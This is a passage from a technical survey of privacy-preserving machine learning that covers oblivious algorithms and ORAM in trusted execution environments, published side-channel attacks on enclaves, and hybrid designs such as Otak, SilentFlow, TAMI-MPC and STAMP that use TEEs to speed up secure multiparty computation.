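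Reading seven entries instead of three takes almost no extra time, but the number of entries doubles with each level of the tree. With 20 levels of questions, an ordinary program reads 21 entries per patient and an oblivious one reads more than two million. A system by Tamrakar and colleagues that checks whether an item is in a dictionary also does this kind of extra reading. As Liu and colleagues describe it, every query takes one full pass through the dictionary, however small the input.

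Sorting needs another method, because ordinary sorting programs move records around according to their values. A sorting network decides in advance which positions to compare. After each comparison, the program writes both values back with the smaller one first, even if they haven't changed places. Here it sorts four ages:

| Positions compared | Ages afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | 71, 38, 64, 52 |
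| 1 and 2 | 38, 71, 64, 52 |
| 3 and 4 | 38, 71, 52, 64 |
| 1 and 3 | 38, 71, 52, 64 |
| 2 and 4 | 38, 64, 52, 71 |
| 2 and 3 | 38, 52, 64, 71 |

Any other four ages would cause the same ten reads and ten writes. Oblivious sorting can also hide a database filter. To select patients over 65, the program marks each row with a 1 if it matches and a 0 if it doesn't, then sorts the matching rows to the front, so the host can't tell where in the original table they came from.

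Bitonic sort, a common sorting network, takes *n*/2 × *k*(*k* + 1)/2 comparisons to sort *n* = 2ᵏ numbers. For about a million numbers (*k* = 20), that is 110 million comparisons, compared with roughly 20 million for an ordinary sort.

Scanning or sorting a whole table is too slow for a program that only needs to look up a few entries at a time. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides individual lookups by storing the table in a secret random order and changing that order regularly. Lee and colleagues use an old version called square-root ORAM:

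1. The program shuffles the table's *N* entries together with √*N* dummy entries.
2. For each lookup, it first scans a small buffer, the stash, which holds the entries it has fetched since the last shuffle.
3. If the entry isn't in the stash, the program fetches it from the table and adds it to the stash. If it is there, the program fetches an unused dummy. The host sees one new, random-looking address in both cases.
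4. After √*N* lookups, the program reshuffles everything with an oblivious sort.

### What hiding the accesses costs

The slowdown depends on how much the original program's accesses depended on its data:

| Program | How it hides its accesses | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Inference on 11 neural networks | Automatic removal of input-dependent accesses | 17% on average |
| Llama 3.1 tokenizer | Square-root ORAM, not counting reshuffles | 3.6 times |
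| Llama 3.1 tokenizer | Tree-based ORAM | 19.3 times |
| Llama 3.1 tokenizer | Square-root ORAM with reshuffles | 114 times |
| Tokenizers in *TDXRay* | Simple oblivious table | 53 to 369 times |
| Llama 3.1 tokenizer | Running on the GPU, out of the host's sight | 632 times |

The first row comes from *Privado* (2018), a system that converts existing machine learning software for use in SGX enclaves. The other rows come from Lee and colleagues, who took the *TDXRay* figures from the *TDXRay* paper. Tree-based ORAM arranges the table as a tree and reads a whole path for each lookup, so it never has to reshuffle everything at once. The GPU does badly because it is built to do the same operation on many numbers at once, while each step of a tokenizer depends on the previous one.

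Tokenization normally takes 3 to 10% of the time a user waits for the first token. But tree-based ORAM made that wait 3.1 times as long on average, and 5.1 times as long for Gemma-3 4B, the smallest model tested.

Lee and colleagues removed nearly all of this delay by using the fact that a tokenizer's tables never change. Their system, OTRO, keeps several copies of the tables, each in its own random order, so that it can use one for lookups while reshuffling others in the background. It also splits long prompts into chunks, so the CPU can tokenize one chunk while the GPU processes the previous one. On a TDX machine with an H100, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B began answering production-length prompts as quickly as without protection. Lee and colleagues do not report this result for Gemma-3 4B.

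The comparison slightly favors OTRO because the team switched off the tokenizer's cache in every configuration, including the unprotected one, whereas an ordinary server would leave it on. The cache leaks information because whether it already holds a result depends on the prompt.

OTRO's copies take up memory, and its method works only for read-only tables. A hospital database that changes during use would need a different approach.

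For training and data analysis, the usual approach is to rewrite the algorithms. Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues did this for support vector machines, matrix factorization, neural networks, decision trees and k-means clustering in *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (2016). In their system, several organisations send their records to an SGX enclave, which trains a joint model. The algorithms use a small library of oblivious operations, and their memory accesses depend only on public facts such as the dataset's size.

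The five methods differ in how much their memory accesses depend on the data. Neural networks mostly go through their data in a fixed order, so making them oblivious should add little computation. Decision trees send each record down a path that depends on its contents, so making them oblivious adds much more.

With BigMatrix, by Shaon and colleagues, the analyst doesn't have to think about hiding memory accesses. The analyst writes a program in a Python-like language, using operations on whole matrices and vectors. Liu and colleagues explain that the system loads encrypted matrices block by block and carries out each operation obliviously. The analyst can't select a single row efficiently, because hiding which row was selected would require reading the others too. Li and colleagues also list ObliJoin, a system for joining database tables, among the designs that combine an enclave with oblivious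 operations.

### How much of the lead over MPC remains

MPC protocols are oblivious by construction. A server that holds only shares can't skip a branch or choose an address based on a secret it doesn't know. An ordinary enclave program can take these shortcuts, and making it oblivious removes them, along with part of its speed advantage over MPC.

Felsen and colleagues' system, which Liu and colleagues also review, turns a function into a Boolean circuit and evaluates every gate inside SGX. Many MPC protocols also compute with Boolean circuits. Using a universal circuit, which can compute any function up to a certain size, also lets one party keep the function itself secret.

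Each operation still takes far less work in an enclave than in MPC. Sorting a million numbers obliviously inside an enclave takes 110 million comparisons, about five times as many as an ordinary sort, but each needs only a few processor instructions. With the two-party comparison protocol described earlier, which uses 60 oblivious transfers for each pair of numbers, the same sorting network would use 6.6 billion transfers. Each of its 210 layers would take five rounds for the comparisons and at least one more for the swaps. With a delay of 70 milliseconds, network waiting alone would take about a minute and a half. MPC systems can use sorting methods that suit them better, so this overstates the gap for a system like ORQ.

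Ohrimenko and colleagues also found that their oblivious algorithms had overheads several orders of magnitude lower than earlier MPC-based approaches. MPC has improved a lot since 2016, so the exact gap is out of date, but judging by the table in the earlier section on costs, it still seems large for neural networks. If hiding its memory accesses slowed the enclave by 17%, as in *Privado*, SGX's lead on ResNet18 with the slow network would fall only from 176-fold to about 150-fold.

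The gap between MPC and SGX would narrow more for programs that depend heavily on lookups. A 19-fold slowdown is about the size of the gap for some of the small networks in that table, at least on the slow link. An organisation with a fast network and a willing partner has less reason to prefer an enclave for such programs.

### What a fixed sequence does not hide

Even with fixed addresses, the host may learn something about the values an enclave writes. Server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so if a program overwrites a number with the same number, the encrypted data doesn't change. ReLU makes this common, because it often writes zeros to memory that already contains zeros. If a layer writes 0, 3, 0 and 7 there, an observer sees only the second and fourth places change, and can conclude that the first and third numbers were zero or negative before the ReLU.

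*CIPHERSTEAL* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed images and videos from these traces. The attacker must observe the encrypted memory and must already have sent its own data to the same network, but doesn't need to know the network's weights. In PyTorch, the network gave the reconstruction the same label as the user's original image for 82% of faces and 77% of chest X-rays. The attacker had no photos of the same people, and had X-rays from only some of the categories.

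The same group had already used such traces to steal models. In *HyperTheft* (2024), they trained a network that generates weights for a substitute model from a trace. For tasks with two classes, they needed to observe only one run and never sent the victim a query. The substitutes reached 77 to 97% accuracy, compared with 90 to 98% for the originals. With ten classes, they needed at least ten runs. A simple substitute for ResNet got 68 to 73% right, but a vote among 11 substitutes generated from the same traces got 88 to 89%.

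A substitute does the same job as the original with different weights. The experiments covered image classifiers and a stock-price predictor, so they don't show that anyone could copy a large language model this way.

Both papers used two tools to record the traces. The finer one didn't work with current SEV-SNP firmware, so the researchers simulated it. They report identical results on the programs where they could run both. With the coarser tool, consistency in *CIPHERSTEAL* fell to 73% for faces and 51% for X-rays. On AMD chips with ciphertext hiding, the attack would need an interposer. Adding a fresh random mask to each number before writing it could protect a program, but would take extra time.

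Lengths and timing can leak information too. OTRO hides which entries the tokenizer reads and rounds up the number of lookups, but the host can still see the prompt's length in bytes and how long the work takes. Lee and colleagues suggest grouping requests into a few standard lengths. The merging step also reveals each word's length and token count. When a job runs in several enclaves, the messages between them can leak information as well, for example by revealing how many records a sort sends to each machine.

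Power measurements are harder to defend against in software. Liu and colleagues cite attacks that recovered secrets from constant-time programs by measuring the processor's power consumption. Even a program that performs the same instructions on the same addresses every time can use slightly more power for some values than for others.

They also describe speculative execution attacks, which exploit work that a processor does in advance and then discards. These attacks can read arbitrary secrets inside an enclave, including the attestation key, so the attacker doesn't need the access pattern. In Ohrimenko and colleagues' design, such an attacker would get every contributing organisation's training records, because the enclave decrypts them all before running its oblivious algorithms.

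## Using a TEE to supply the random numbers MPC consumes

Several hybrid designs keep all inputs out of the TEE so that it can't leak them. They use the TEE only in place of a trusted dealer, to produce correlated randomness such as Beaver triples and random oblivious transfers. The servers then compute on secret shares outside the enclave, as in ordinary MPC.

In many protocols, the correlated randomness takes more resources than everything else. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design called DFA, which puts a small trusted module next to each server's GPU. The modules generate keys for function secret sharing on the spot, so nobody has to send or store them. For one BERT-base prediction, this cut the offline traffic from 17.1 gigabytes to 0.1 and the time on a local network from 18.8 seconds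 to 1.42.

In the earlier multiplication of 7 by 5, the two servers used up a triple with *a* = 12, *b* = 30 and *c* = 60. Suppose each server has an enclave, and the two enclaves hold the same secret seed, a short random number from which a program can compute as many random-looking numbers as it needs. Both enclaves can then compute the whole triple and all six shares. Server A's enclave gives its server 50, 17 and 90, and server B's gives its server 62, 13 and 70. The triple never crosses the network, and neither enclave sees the 7 or the 5.

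A TEE used as a dealer holds only random numbers, whereas in designs such as Huang and colleagues' STAMP the TEE computes on readable intermediate values. An attacker who read everything inside the dealer would learn nothing about the inputs from the random numbers alone, but could recover the inputs by combining those numbers with the messages between the servers.

### Chameleon and semi-trusted hardware

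According to Liu and colleagues, Chameleon, a 2018 system by Riazi and colleagues, was the first proposal to use a TEE in this way. In Chameleon, a semi-honest third party deals correlated randomness during the offline phase and takes no part in the computation on the inputs. Chameleon also uses this third party to speed up dot products, the sums of products that make up a matrix multiplication.

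Chameleon needs its TEE to keep the random numbers secret from the servers. Liu and colleagues place it among the designs that don't need the TEE to keep secrets, which is right only for the inputs.

*Correlated Randomness Teleportation via Semi-trusted Hardware* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this condition. It addresses the risk that the chip's maker could build in a back door and leak secrets, for instance inside the signatures that SGX produces for attestation. In its model, an attacker may read everything the hardware receives or replace its program. The attacker may corrupt either the hardware or one of the two parties, but not both.

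Their protocol for random oblivious transfer needs a TEE only on the receiver's machine:

1. The sender picks a seed and sends it to the receiver's enclave over an encrypted channel. The receiver picks another seed and also gives it to the enclave.
2. The sender expands its seed into pairs of random messages, and the receiver expands its own into random choice bits.
3. The enclave has both seeds, so it can compute the same pairs and the same choices. It gives the receiver the chosen message from each pair.

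Two short seeds are enough for any number of oblivious transfers. For ten million transfers, the receiver needed 0.10 seconds. With IKNP, a classic protocol for the same task, it needed 1.5 seconds on a local network and 14 seconds on a 12.5 MB/s link. Recent protocols send far less data than IKNP, so the speedup over them would be smaller.

A corrupt enclave could also supply wrong values. To catch this, Lu and colleagues have the enclave add a hash of each message that the receiver did not choose. The sender separately sends one hash covering the complete list, and the receiver checks the enclave's values against it. *Do Not Skip Over the Offline* (2025) has a similar aim. It presents HPCG, a generator built on small security hardware that produces many kinds of correlated randomness with provable correctness.

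Lu and colleagues also applied their method to garbled circuits, a form of two-party computation in which one party encrypts a Boolean circuit gate by gate and the other evaluates it. Sending the encrypted gates is the main bottleneck, so they had an enclave on the evaluator's machine generate them from a seed. On the slow link, the whole computation ran 43 to 47 times faster for three standard circuits. This enclave does receive one of two random shares of the evaluator's input. The other party gets the second share, and neither share reveals anything alone.

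### Less code and more than one maker

In *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*, Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce the trust placed in the dealer. Their system, Otak, runs private prediction on two semi-honest servers at different cloud companies, with both the model and the input secret-shared between them.

Any code inside an enclave may contain bugs or leak through its memory accesses, so they moved as much as possible out of it:

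- All work on the inputs runs on ordinary machines. At this stage the TEEs still produced Beaver triples for the linear steps and function-secret-sharing keys for the non-linear ones.
- Producing triples requires code for matrix products and for storing large matrices outside the enclave between requests. Otak leaves this work to the two servers' ordinary machines, which use homomorphic secret sharing, a technique that lets each server compute its share of a product without talking to the other.
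- The TEEs now only generate keys. Nawaz and colleagues expressed ReLU, max-pooling and other non-linear steps through two simple functions, one that is non-zero at a single point and one that is non-zero on an interval. The enclave needs key-generation code for just these two.

About 1,300 lines of code remain inside the TEE. Privado, which runs the whole neural network in SGX, has 19,000, and TF Trusted, a similar system, has 38,000.

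Even a very short program is exposed if the chip's security fails. A second version of Otak therefore uses three TEEs at each server, each from a different maker. Each maker's TEE contributes its own random number, and the mask is the sum of the three. The three TEEs then run a small MPC protocol among themselves to produce the keys. The data stay secret even if an attacker observes one server and breaks one maker's TEEs at both servers.

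With a general-purpose protocol, the three TEEs would exchange 1.6 megabytes per key, mostly to expand a random seed under MPC. Nawaz and colleagues instead give each TEE a third of the seed to expand on its own processor, and prove that this is safe. This reduces the traffic to 60 kilobytes per key.

The table compares both versions with garbled circuits, the usual method for ReLU in two-party systems at the time. The garbled-circuit figures in the last column come from DELPHI, an earlier two-party system.

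| Method | CPU time per ReLU | Traffic between the two clouds | Traffic inside the clouds | Cost of 1,000 predictions (ResNet-32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled circuits | 0.45 ms | 8.3 KB | none | $302 |
| Otak, one TEE per server | 1.3 ms | 18 bytes | 13.9 KB | $11 |
| Otak, three TEEs per server | 5.8 ms | 18 bytes | 337 KB | $56 |

Otak is cheaper mainly because cloud companies charge for traffic that leaves their network but not for traffic within one zone. It isn't always faster, and its predictions took up to ten times as long as DELPHI's. However, DELPHI solves an easier problem because it lets one server see the model.

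Cloud companies offered only SGX in 2020, so the test of Otak's three-maker version used two SGX machines and an ordinary AMD machine as stand-ins for TEEs from three makers. Customers can now rent both Intel and AMD TEEs. But the interposer Chuang and colleagues built for TEE.fail worked against both, so someone with physical access might break two of the three TEEs at once, and Otak tolerates only one broken TEE.

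### SilentFlow

*Silentflow* (Li, Totonchi Asl et al., 2025) is designed for clients such as wearable medical devices, which have too little memory to store the oblivious transfers for a whole prediction and so generate them in small batches. Modern protocols exchange messages to create a few correlated values, then expand these locally into millions. Each new batch still starts with an exchange, which is slow on a mobile network.

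SilentFlow generates correlated oblivious transfers, which a hash function then turns into random ones. The sender holds a random string *v* and a fixed secret string Δ. The receiver holds a random bit *u* and the string *v* ⊕ *u*Δ, which equals *v* if the bit is 0 and *v* ⊕ Δ if it is 1. (The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which combines two bits into 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same.) The steps are:

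1. An enclave on each side contributes a random number, and the sum becomes their common seed.
2. Both enclaves derive the same short list of values *u* and *v* and the same Δ from the seed. The sender's enclave releases *v* and Δ to the sender, and the receiver's enclave releases *u* and *v* ⊕ *u*Δ to the receiver.
3. For each batch, both enclaves derive the starting values of new binary trees, in which every node determines its two children. The sender receives the starting values and computes all the leaves. The receiver's enclave follows one path down each tree and releases only the nodes beside the path. The receiver can then compute every leaf except the last one on the path, which it receives with Δ added.
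4. The two parties' lists of leaves now agree except at a few positions, where they differ by Δ. Each party mixes its list with the values from step 2, using a public matrix, and obtains a large number of correlated oblivious transfers.

Earlier protocols need an oblivious transfer at every level of every tree in step 3, whereas SilentFlow sends no messages over the network after the setup. Its enclaves also do very little computing. Only the receiver's enclave has to follow a path down each tree, and the parties' ordinary processors do the rest.

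Generating ten million correlated transfers took about 1.23 seconds on all three networks tested. Ferret, the protocol that Cheetah uses, took 9.7 seconds on the local network and 21.6 seconds on a simulated mobile network with a bandwidth of 12.5 megabytes per second and a delay of 80 milliseconds. Part of the speedup comes from a custom accelerator on a reprogrammable chip, which ran the local computation ten times as fast as Ferret's method.

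The accelerator also accounts for much of the speedup for a whole prediction. The time for a ResNet-50 prediction under Cheetah fell from 500 to 145 seconds on the local network and from 1,013 to 256 seconds on the mobile one. Li and colleagues attribute the local network speedup mainly to the accelerator, since messages take little time there. If the accelerator saves about the same 355 seconds on the mobile network, eliminating messages saves the other 400 or so.

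### TAMI-MPC

SilentFlow speeds up the supply of oblivious transfers but does not change the comparison protocol. TAMI-MPC, from the same group, changes that protocol, which normally takes 60 oblivious transfers and five rounds to compare 32-bit numbers.

Comparing four-bit blocks takes two of those rounds. In the first, the receiver XORs its block with a random choice and sends the result, so that the sender can arrange its 16 messages. Li and colleagues noticed that after a linear layer, one of the two numbers being compared is always a random mask that the server added to protect its weights. The mask doesn't depend on the client's input, so both enclaves can derive it from their common seed, along with the random choice. Each enclave then releases only the XOR of the block and the choice, so the receiver no longer needs to send anything. For example, if the block is 9 (1001 in binary)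 and the choice is 3 (0011), each enclave releases 10 (1010).

The remaining three rounds merge the blocks. One number is smaller than the other if its top block is smaller, or if the top blocks are equal and the next block is smaller, and so on. Each of these conditions is a product of hidden bits. Beaver triples multiply two bits at a time, so a product of eight bits takes three rounds, whereas TAMI-MPC computes the same product in one round.

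Suppose the servers want the product of three secret bits *x*, *y* and *z*. The enclaves choose random bits *r*, *s* and *t* and give each server a share of *r*, *s*, *t*, *rs*, *rt*, *st* and *rst*. The servers then open the masked bits *X* = *x* ⊕ *r*, *Y* = *y* ⊕ *s* and *Z* = *z* ⊕ *t*. Since *x* = *X* ⊕ *r*, and likewise for the others, multiplying out gives

*xyz* = *XYZ* ⊕ *rYZ* ⊕ *sXZ* ⊕ *tXY* ⊕ *rsZ* ⊕ *rtY* ⊕ *stX* ⊕ *rst*

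Every term is a public bit multiplied by something the servers already hold in shares. Here is an example in which all three secret bits are 1:

| Value | Server A's share | Server B's share | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *y* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *z* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *r* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *s* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *t* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *rt* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *rst* | 1 | 1 | 0 |

1. Each server XORs its shares of the secret bits with its shares of the random ones. Server A sends 1, 1, 0 and server B sends 1, 0, 0. Both now know that *X* = 0, *Y* = 1 and *Z* = 0.
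2. Because *X* and *Z* are 0, only the terms *rtY* and *rst* remain. Server A computes 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 and server B computes 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. These are shares of 1, the right answer.

The drawback is that this uses more randomness. A product of three bits uses seven shared random values, and a product of eight uses 255. Without the enclaves, the parties would have to create all of these with oblivious transfers. Li and colleagues reduce the number by reusing values when the same bit appears in several products. This is safe because the servers open the same masked bit each time. Reusing a mask for a different secret would leak information, as the earlier example with 95 and 97 showed.

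The enclaves can also release one server's half of the exchange in step 1, because that server's shares of the block results are random numbers chosen in advance. Only the other server has to send anything. For eight blocks, the traffic for merging falls from 56 bits to 7. The whole comparison needs two rounds instead of five, and 32 oblivious transfers instead of 60, with SilentFlow supplying all 32.

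Li and colleagues also say that comparing the blocks takes 32 bits of traffic, down from 160. The 32-bit figure seems too low, because in the protocol they describe the sender still sends 16 one-bit messages for each of the eight blocks, or 128 bits in total.

### What the protocol gained and what the accelerator gained

TAMI-MPC also comes with an accelerator, and the times for whole predictions combine its effect with that of the protocol:

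| Model and baseline | Network | Baseline | TAMI-MPC | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Cheetah | Local | 168 s | about 88 s | 1.9 |
| ResNet-50, Cheetah | Mobile | about 525 s | 108 s | 4.86 |
| BERT-base, BumbleBee | Local | 701 s | 272 s | 2.57 |
| BERT-base, BumbleBee | Mobile | 2,828 s | 380 s | 7.44 |

Comparing the two networks gives a rough estimate of how much time the protocol saves and how much the accelerator saves. Moving from the local to the mobile network added more than 2,100 seconds to BumbleBee's time and 108 seconds to TAMI-MPC's. An accelerator can't shorten the wait for messages, so the gap between these increases must come from the protocol. If the accelerator saves the same amount of time on either network, the protocol accounts for about four-fifths of the saving on the mobile network for both models.

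On the local network, the accelerator probably matters more. It cut the time for 200,000 comparisons from 608 milliseconds to about 180, mostly by computing the hash functions for the block comparisons faster. The merging step fell from 117 milliseconds to 1.5, but part of that drop comes from the new protocol, since the baseline used Beaver triples.

A later accelerator from the same group, which doesn't use a TEE, gained much less. Totonchi Asl and colleagues report a speedup of up to 1.26 times on ResNet-50 and 1.21 times on a single layer of BERT-base. The two evaluations used different hardware and networks, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the view that most of TAMI-MPC's advantage comes from sending fewer messages.

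The ResNet-50 client in the TAMI-MPC tests had one 800 MHz core and 512 MB of memory. An ordinary laptop would run the baseline's computation faster, so the accelerator would probably help less there. The protocol's savings would still depend on the network.

### Authenticated triples for small devices

SilentFlow and TAMI-MPC assume that both parties follow the protocol during the online phase. *TEE-Assisted Authenticated MPC for Resource Constrained Edge Intelligence* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) protects against cheating by having the dealer supply triples whose shares carry tags. The tags let the parties detect changes, such as server B's false 12 in the earlier example.

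This system is for large groups of small devices that can't all stay online. An SGX enclave gives the devices random material in advance and takes no part in the computation afterward. When a task arrives, a smaller committee combines the devices' shares and does the multiplications. With a million triples and three recipients, preparation ran about 12 times as fast as MASCOT, a software-only protocol for the same job. The prototype also rejected tampered messages in tests, and in a separate test it prepared one set of material for 100,000 recipients.

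One enclave creates all of this material, so the scheme explicitly assumes that the TEE is trustworthy. An attacker inside the enclave would learn the masks and probably enough to forge the tags.

### What a break-in reveals

The designs differ in which break-ins they are meant to survive:

| Design | Secrets inside the TEE | What the security argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | The randomness it deals | The dealer doesn't collude with either server |
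| Semi-trusted hardware | Both parties' seeds | An attacker controls the hardware or one party, but not both |
| Otak, three TEEs | Each maker's part of the masks | At most one maker's TEEs fail |
| SilentFlow | A common seed on both sides | Inputs stay safe because the TEE never sees them |
| TAMI-MPC | A common seed, masks and random choices | Any break-in happens after the enclaves have discarded the masks and choices |
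| Wang and colleagues | All triples and their tags | The TEE is trustworthy |

The SilentFlow paper states that client data and model parameters remain secure even if the TEE is compromised. This claim is too strong. Suppose server A's block is 9. A's 16 messages encode whether 9 is smaller than each number from 0 to 15, all hidden by the same random bit, and server B should be able to open only one of them. But B's enclave also holds Δ. If B extracts it, B can open all 16 messages and see the answer change between 9 and 10. The random bit may flip every answer, but it doesn't move the point where they change, so B learns that the block is 9.

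TAMI-MPC makes a narrower claim. Li and colleagues concede that the masks and random choices would be dangerous if they leaked, since a mask could reveal model weights. The enclaves therefore discard both after releasing their XOR, so a break-in during the online phase should expose nothing.

That claim holds if nothing else in the enclave can reproduce the discarded values. But the common seed can, and Li and colleagues don't describe erasing or replacing it. The phases are also less separate than claimed, because a small client can't store all its randomness in advance, so its enclave has to generate more between batches while the prediction is under way. An attacker who breaks in then would learn at least the masks for the remaining batches.

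A server can follow the protocol during the computation and still log every message. If its operator extracts the seed a year later, the operator can recompute the old masks and remove them from the logged messages. Evans and colleagues defended semi-honest security partly because it protects against someone who steals stored data later, but that protection is lost if the seed survives.

The proof by Lu and colleagues explicitly assumes an encrypted channel between the two parties, so a chip maker that knows the seeds still can't read the messages. This answers the worry about back doors quite well. But their model excludes an attacker who controls both a party and its TEE, so the proof doesn't cover a party that breaks into its own TEE. A party could do this with an interposer on its own machine.

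In an ordinary two-party protocol between Munich and Rome, Munich doesn't have to trust any hardware in Rome. If their enclaves share a seed, however, a break-in at either enclave can expose both hospitals' data, and Rome's technicians have physical access to the one in Rome. With a stolen attestation key, Rome could also pass off an ordinary program as its enclave and receive the seed directly.

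Xue and colleagues published the most detailed criticism of using a TEE as the dealer. It concerns DFA, but much of it applies to similar designs. Even if the trusted module works perfectly, a malicious host can change shares on their way in or out, or swap data after it has been checked. It can also reset the module so that it deals the same masks twice, which reveals the differences between the masked secrets. Attestation doesn't prevent any of this, because it only identifies the code inside the module.

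Their own design, VIGOR-DFA, adds tags to all shares, records which random values the module has used, and withholds results until the checks succeed. Using a performance model calibrated on DFA, they estimate that a BERT-base prediction would take 3.8 seconds, about 2.7 times as long as with DFA. With an external dealer and protection against malicious parties, it would take 43.9 seconds, including 37.6 to distribute the keys.

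However, the module has to see the opened values to check them, and because it already holds the masks, it can then work out the inputs. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their design moves trust into the modules rather than removing it. They also find that function secret sharing then adds no formal secrecy over computing the non-linear steps directly inside the module. Direct computation would take practically the same time, 3.82 seconds against 3.83. A designer who trusts the module that much could therefore let it compute ReLU on readable values.

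## Using a TEE to compute the non-linear steps

A TEE that only supplies random numbers never handles real data, but it can do more of the work if the designers give it access to some. In the designs in this section, the servers multiply matrices on secret shares or under homomorphic encryption, then pass the protected result to an enclave. The enclave removes the protection, computes ReLU, max-pooling or softmax on the plaintext, and returns the output in protected form. Each intermediate value is therefore briefly exposed inside the enclave.

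### Why a small chip might be enough

The argument for this division of labour has three premises:

1. Non-linear steps take up most of the time under MPC.
2. The same steps are trivial on readable numbers.
3. A slow chip can therefore do them without holding up the rest of the computation. Such a chip is easier to protect than a large processor.

The AlexNet measurements described earlier, in which linear steps took only 5% of the time, support premise 1. The premise also seems to hold for Transformers. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026) cites a measurement of BERT-base on 512 tokens under MPC, in which softmax took 67.8% of the time and GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, took 18.6%. *SHAFT* (Kei and Chow, 2025) also attributes the overhead of private Transformers to these functions.

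*CryptoGen* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, describing MPC as efficient for non-linear functions and unsuited to the large matrix products in Transformers. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because *CryptoGen* compares MPC with homomorphic encryption, which is less suited to comparing numbers. The efficiency of a matrix product also depends on the protocol. The three-server method described earlier is much more efficient than a two-server protocol with a secret model.

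ReLU on a readable number takes one comparison, so premise 2 is clearly true for ReLU. Softmax is harder for a small chip because it needs exponentials. Huang and colleagues found that their chip needed less than a second for a million multiplications but more than a minute for a million exponentials. Larger enclaves have trouble with Transformers too. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* that running the non-linear parts of a language model in an enclave causes heavy computation there and heavy traffic to the GPU.

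### One layer in STAMP

STAMP, by Huang and colleagues, is the most fully worked-out test of premise 3. It uses three servers, each with a small security chip similar to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the chip that stores keys in many computers. It assumes that at most one server is malicious and that no two collude.

When the system starts, a certificate authority, usually the manufacturer, vouches for each chip. The chips then agree on secret keys by exchanging messages through the servers, which cannot read the keys. Every chip ends up with the same three keys, so the chips can all generate the same random numbers without further messages.

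Suppose the servers need to multiply 1.5 by 1.5 and apply ReLU. They store numbers in tenths, so the product is 15 × 15 = 225, in hundredths. All arithmetic is modulo 1,000, and the values from 500 to 999 represent negative numbers.

1. Each server multiplies the shares it holds. Between them, the servers can compute all nine products of shares without exchanging anything, because each has two of the three shares of both inputs. Server A gets 610, server B gets 480 and server C gets 135, which add up to 1,225, or 225.
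2. The chips generate three masks that add up to zero: 350, 270 and 380. Server A adds 350 to its number and gets 960. Server B adds 270 and gets 750. C's chip keeps the 380 to itself.
3. A and B send their masked numbers to C. Server C adds its own 135, gets 845 and passes this to its chip.
4. The chip adds 380 and gets 225. It drops the last digit to get back to tenths, which leaves 22. The number is positive, so ReLU keeps it.
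5. The chips generate three new random numbers that add up to zero: 417, 86 and 497. C's chip adds the 22 to the 417 and gives server C the shares 439 and 86. The chips of A and B give their servers 497.
6. Server C sends 86 to A and 439 to B. Each server again holds two of the three shares of 22.

Dropping the digit in step 4 normally requires a separate protocol, but STAMP combines it with ReLU for almost no extra work. The whole layer takes two rounds, in steps 3 and 6, while Falcon+, the paper's MPC baseline, needs ten for ReLU alone. By the paper's analysis, ReLU on one number takes 5 bytes of network traffic instead of 16, plus about 8 bytes between the chip and its server.

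Server C does more work than the others here, so with a batch of inputs, each server takes C's role for a third of them. Max-pooling and normalization work the same way, with a different calculation in step 4.

If one server may be malicious, two chips do each calculation, and the servers compare the results and stop if they differ. This raised ResNet18's time on the slow network from 351 to 772 seconds, but Falcon+ with its own checks took 4,993 seconds.

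### Leaving the exponentials outside

Softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. STAMP lets the untrusted processors compute the powers, using the rule that *e* to the power *a* + *b* is the product of *e* to the power *a* and *e* to the power *b*. Suppose one score is 2, the arithmetic is modulo 10, and the shares are 7, 9 and 6:

1. Server B computes *e*⁷, about 1,097, from the 7. It masks the result with random numbers from its chip and sends it to server C.
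2. Server C holds the 9 and the 6, which add up to 5 modulo 10. It computes *e*⁵, about 148, and passes both results to its chip.
3. The chip removes the mask and multiplies the two, which gives *e*¹².
4. Scores in this example lie between −5 and 5, so the 12 must include an extra 10 from the modular arithmetic. The chip divides by *e*¹⁰, which it has stored, and gets *e*², the right answer.

After doing this for every score, the chip adds up the results, divides each by the total and sends out new shares, without computing an exponential itself.

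Real shares can be as large as 524,288, and *e* to that power has more than 227,000 digits, far too many for ordinary floating-point numbers. STAMP therefore stores each number's exponent separately, in 32 bits. The wider range lets it skip the first step of most softmax protocols, which is finding the largest score to prevent overflow. Kei and Chow note that this step takes more rounds for longer lists. Falcon+ needs more than 2,700 rounds for a softmax over 200 numbers, while STAMP needs two.

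The chip must hold the whole list at once. With 96 kilobytes of memory, it can handle about 3,900 numbers. Attention uses one number per token, so a longer prompt would have to go through the chip in pieces, which would add traffic to and from the server.

### Speed, and what limits it

Huang and colleagues tested the same networks and links as in the earlier comparison with SGX. These are semi-honest results with a GPU at each server, in seconds for 128 inputs:

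| Network | Falcon+, slow network | STAMP, separate chip, slow network | STAMP, built-in chip, slow network | Falcon+, fast network | STAMP, separate chip, fast network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 38.6 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Small Transformer | 321 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Word2Vec | 81.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| VGG16 | 122 | 30 | 17 | 49 | 27 |
| ResNet18 | 1,439 | 351 | 148 | 546 | 310 |

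On the slow network, the separate chip made inference 4 times faster for VGG16 and 63 times faster for the Transformer. The Transformer gained more because nearly all its running time had been spent waiting for messages. Its communication time fell from 317 seconds to 4.6, which corresponds to a drop from 4,500 rounds to roughly 60.

Huang and colleagues report a speedup of 47 times over Falcon+ on Word2Vec. But CryptGPU, another MPC system they tested, took only 47 seconds on that network, so the speedup over the fastest competitor is about 27 times.

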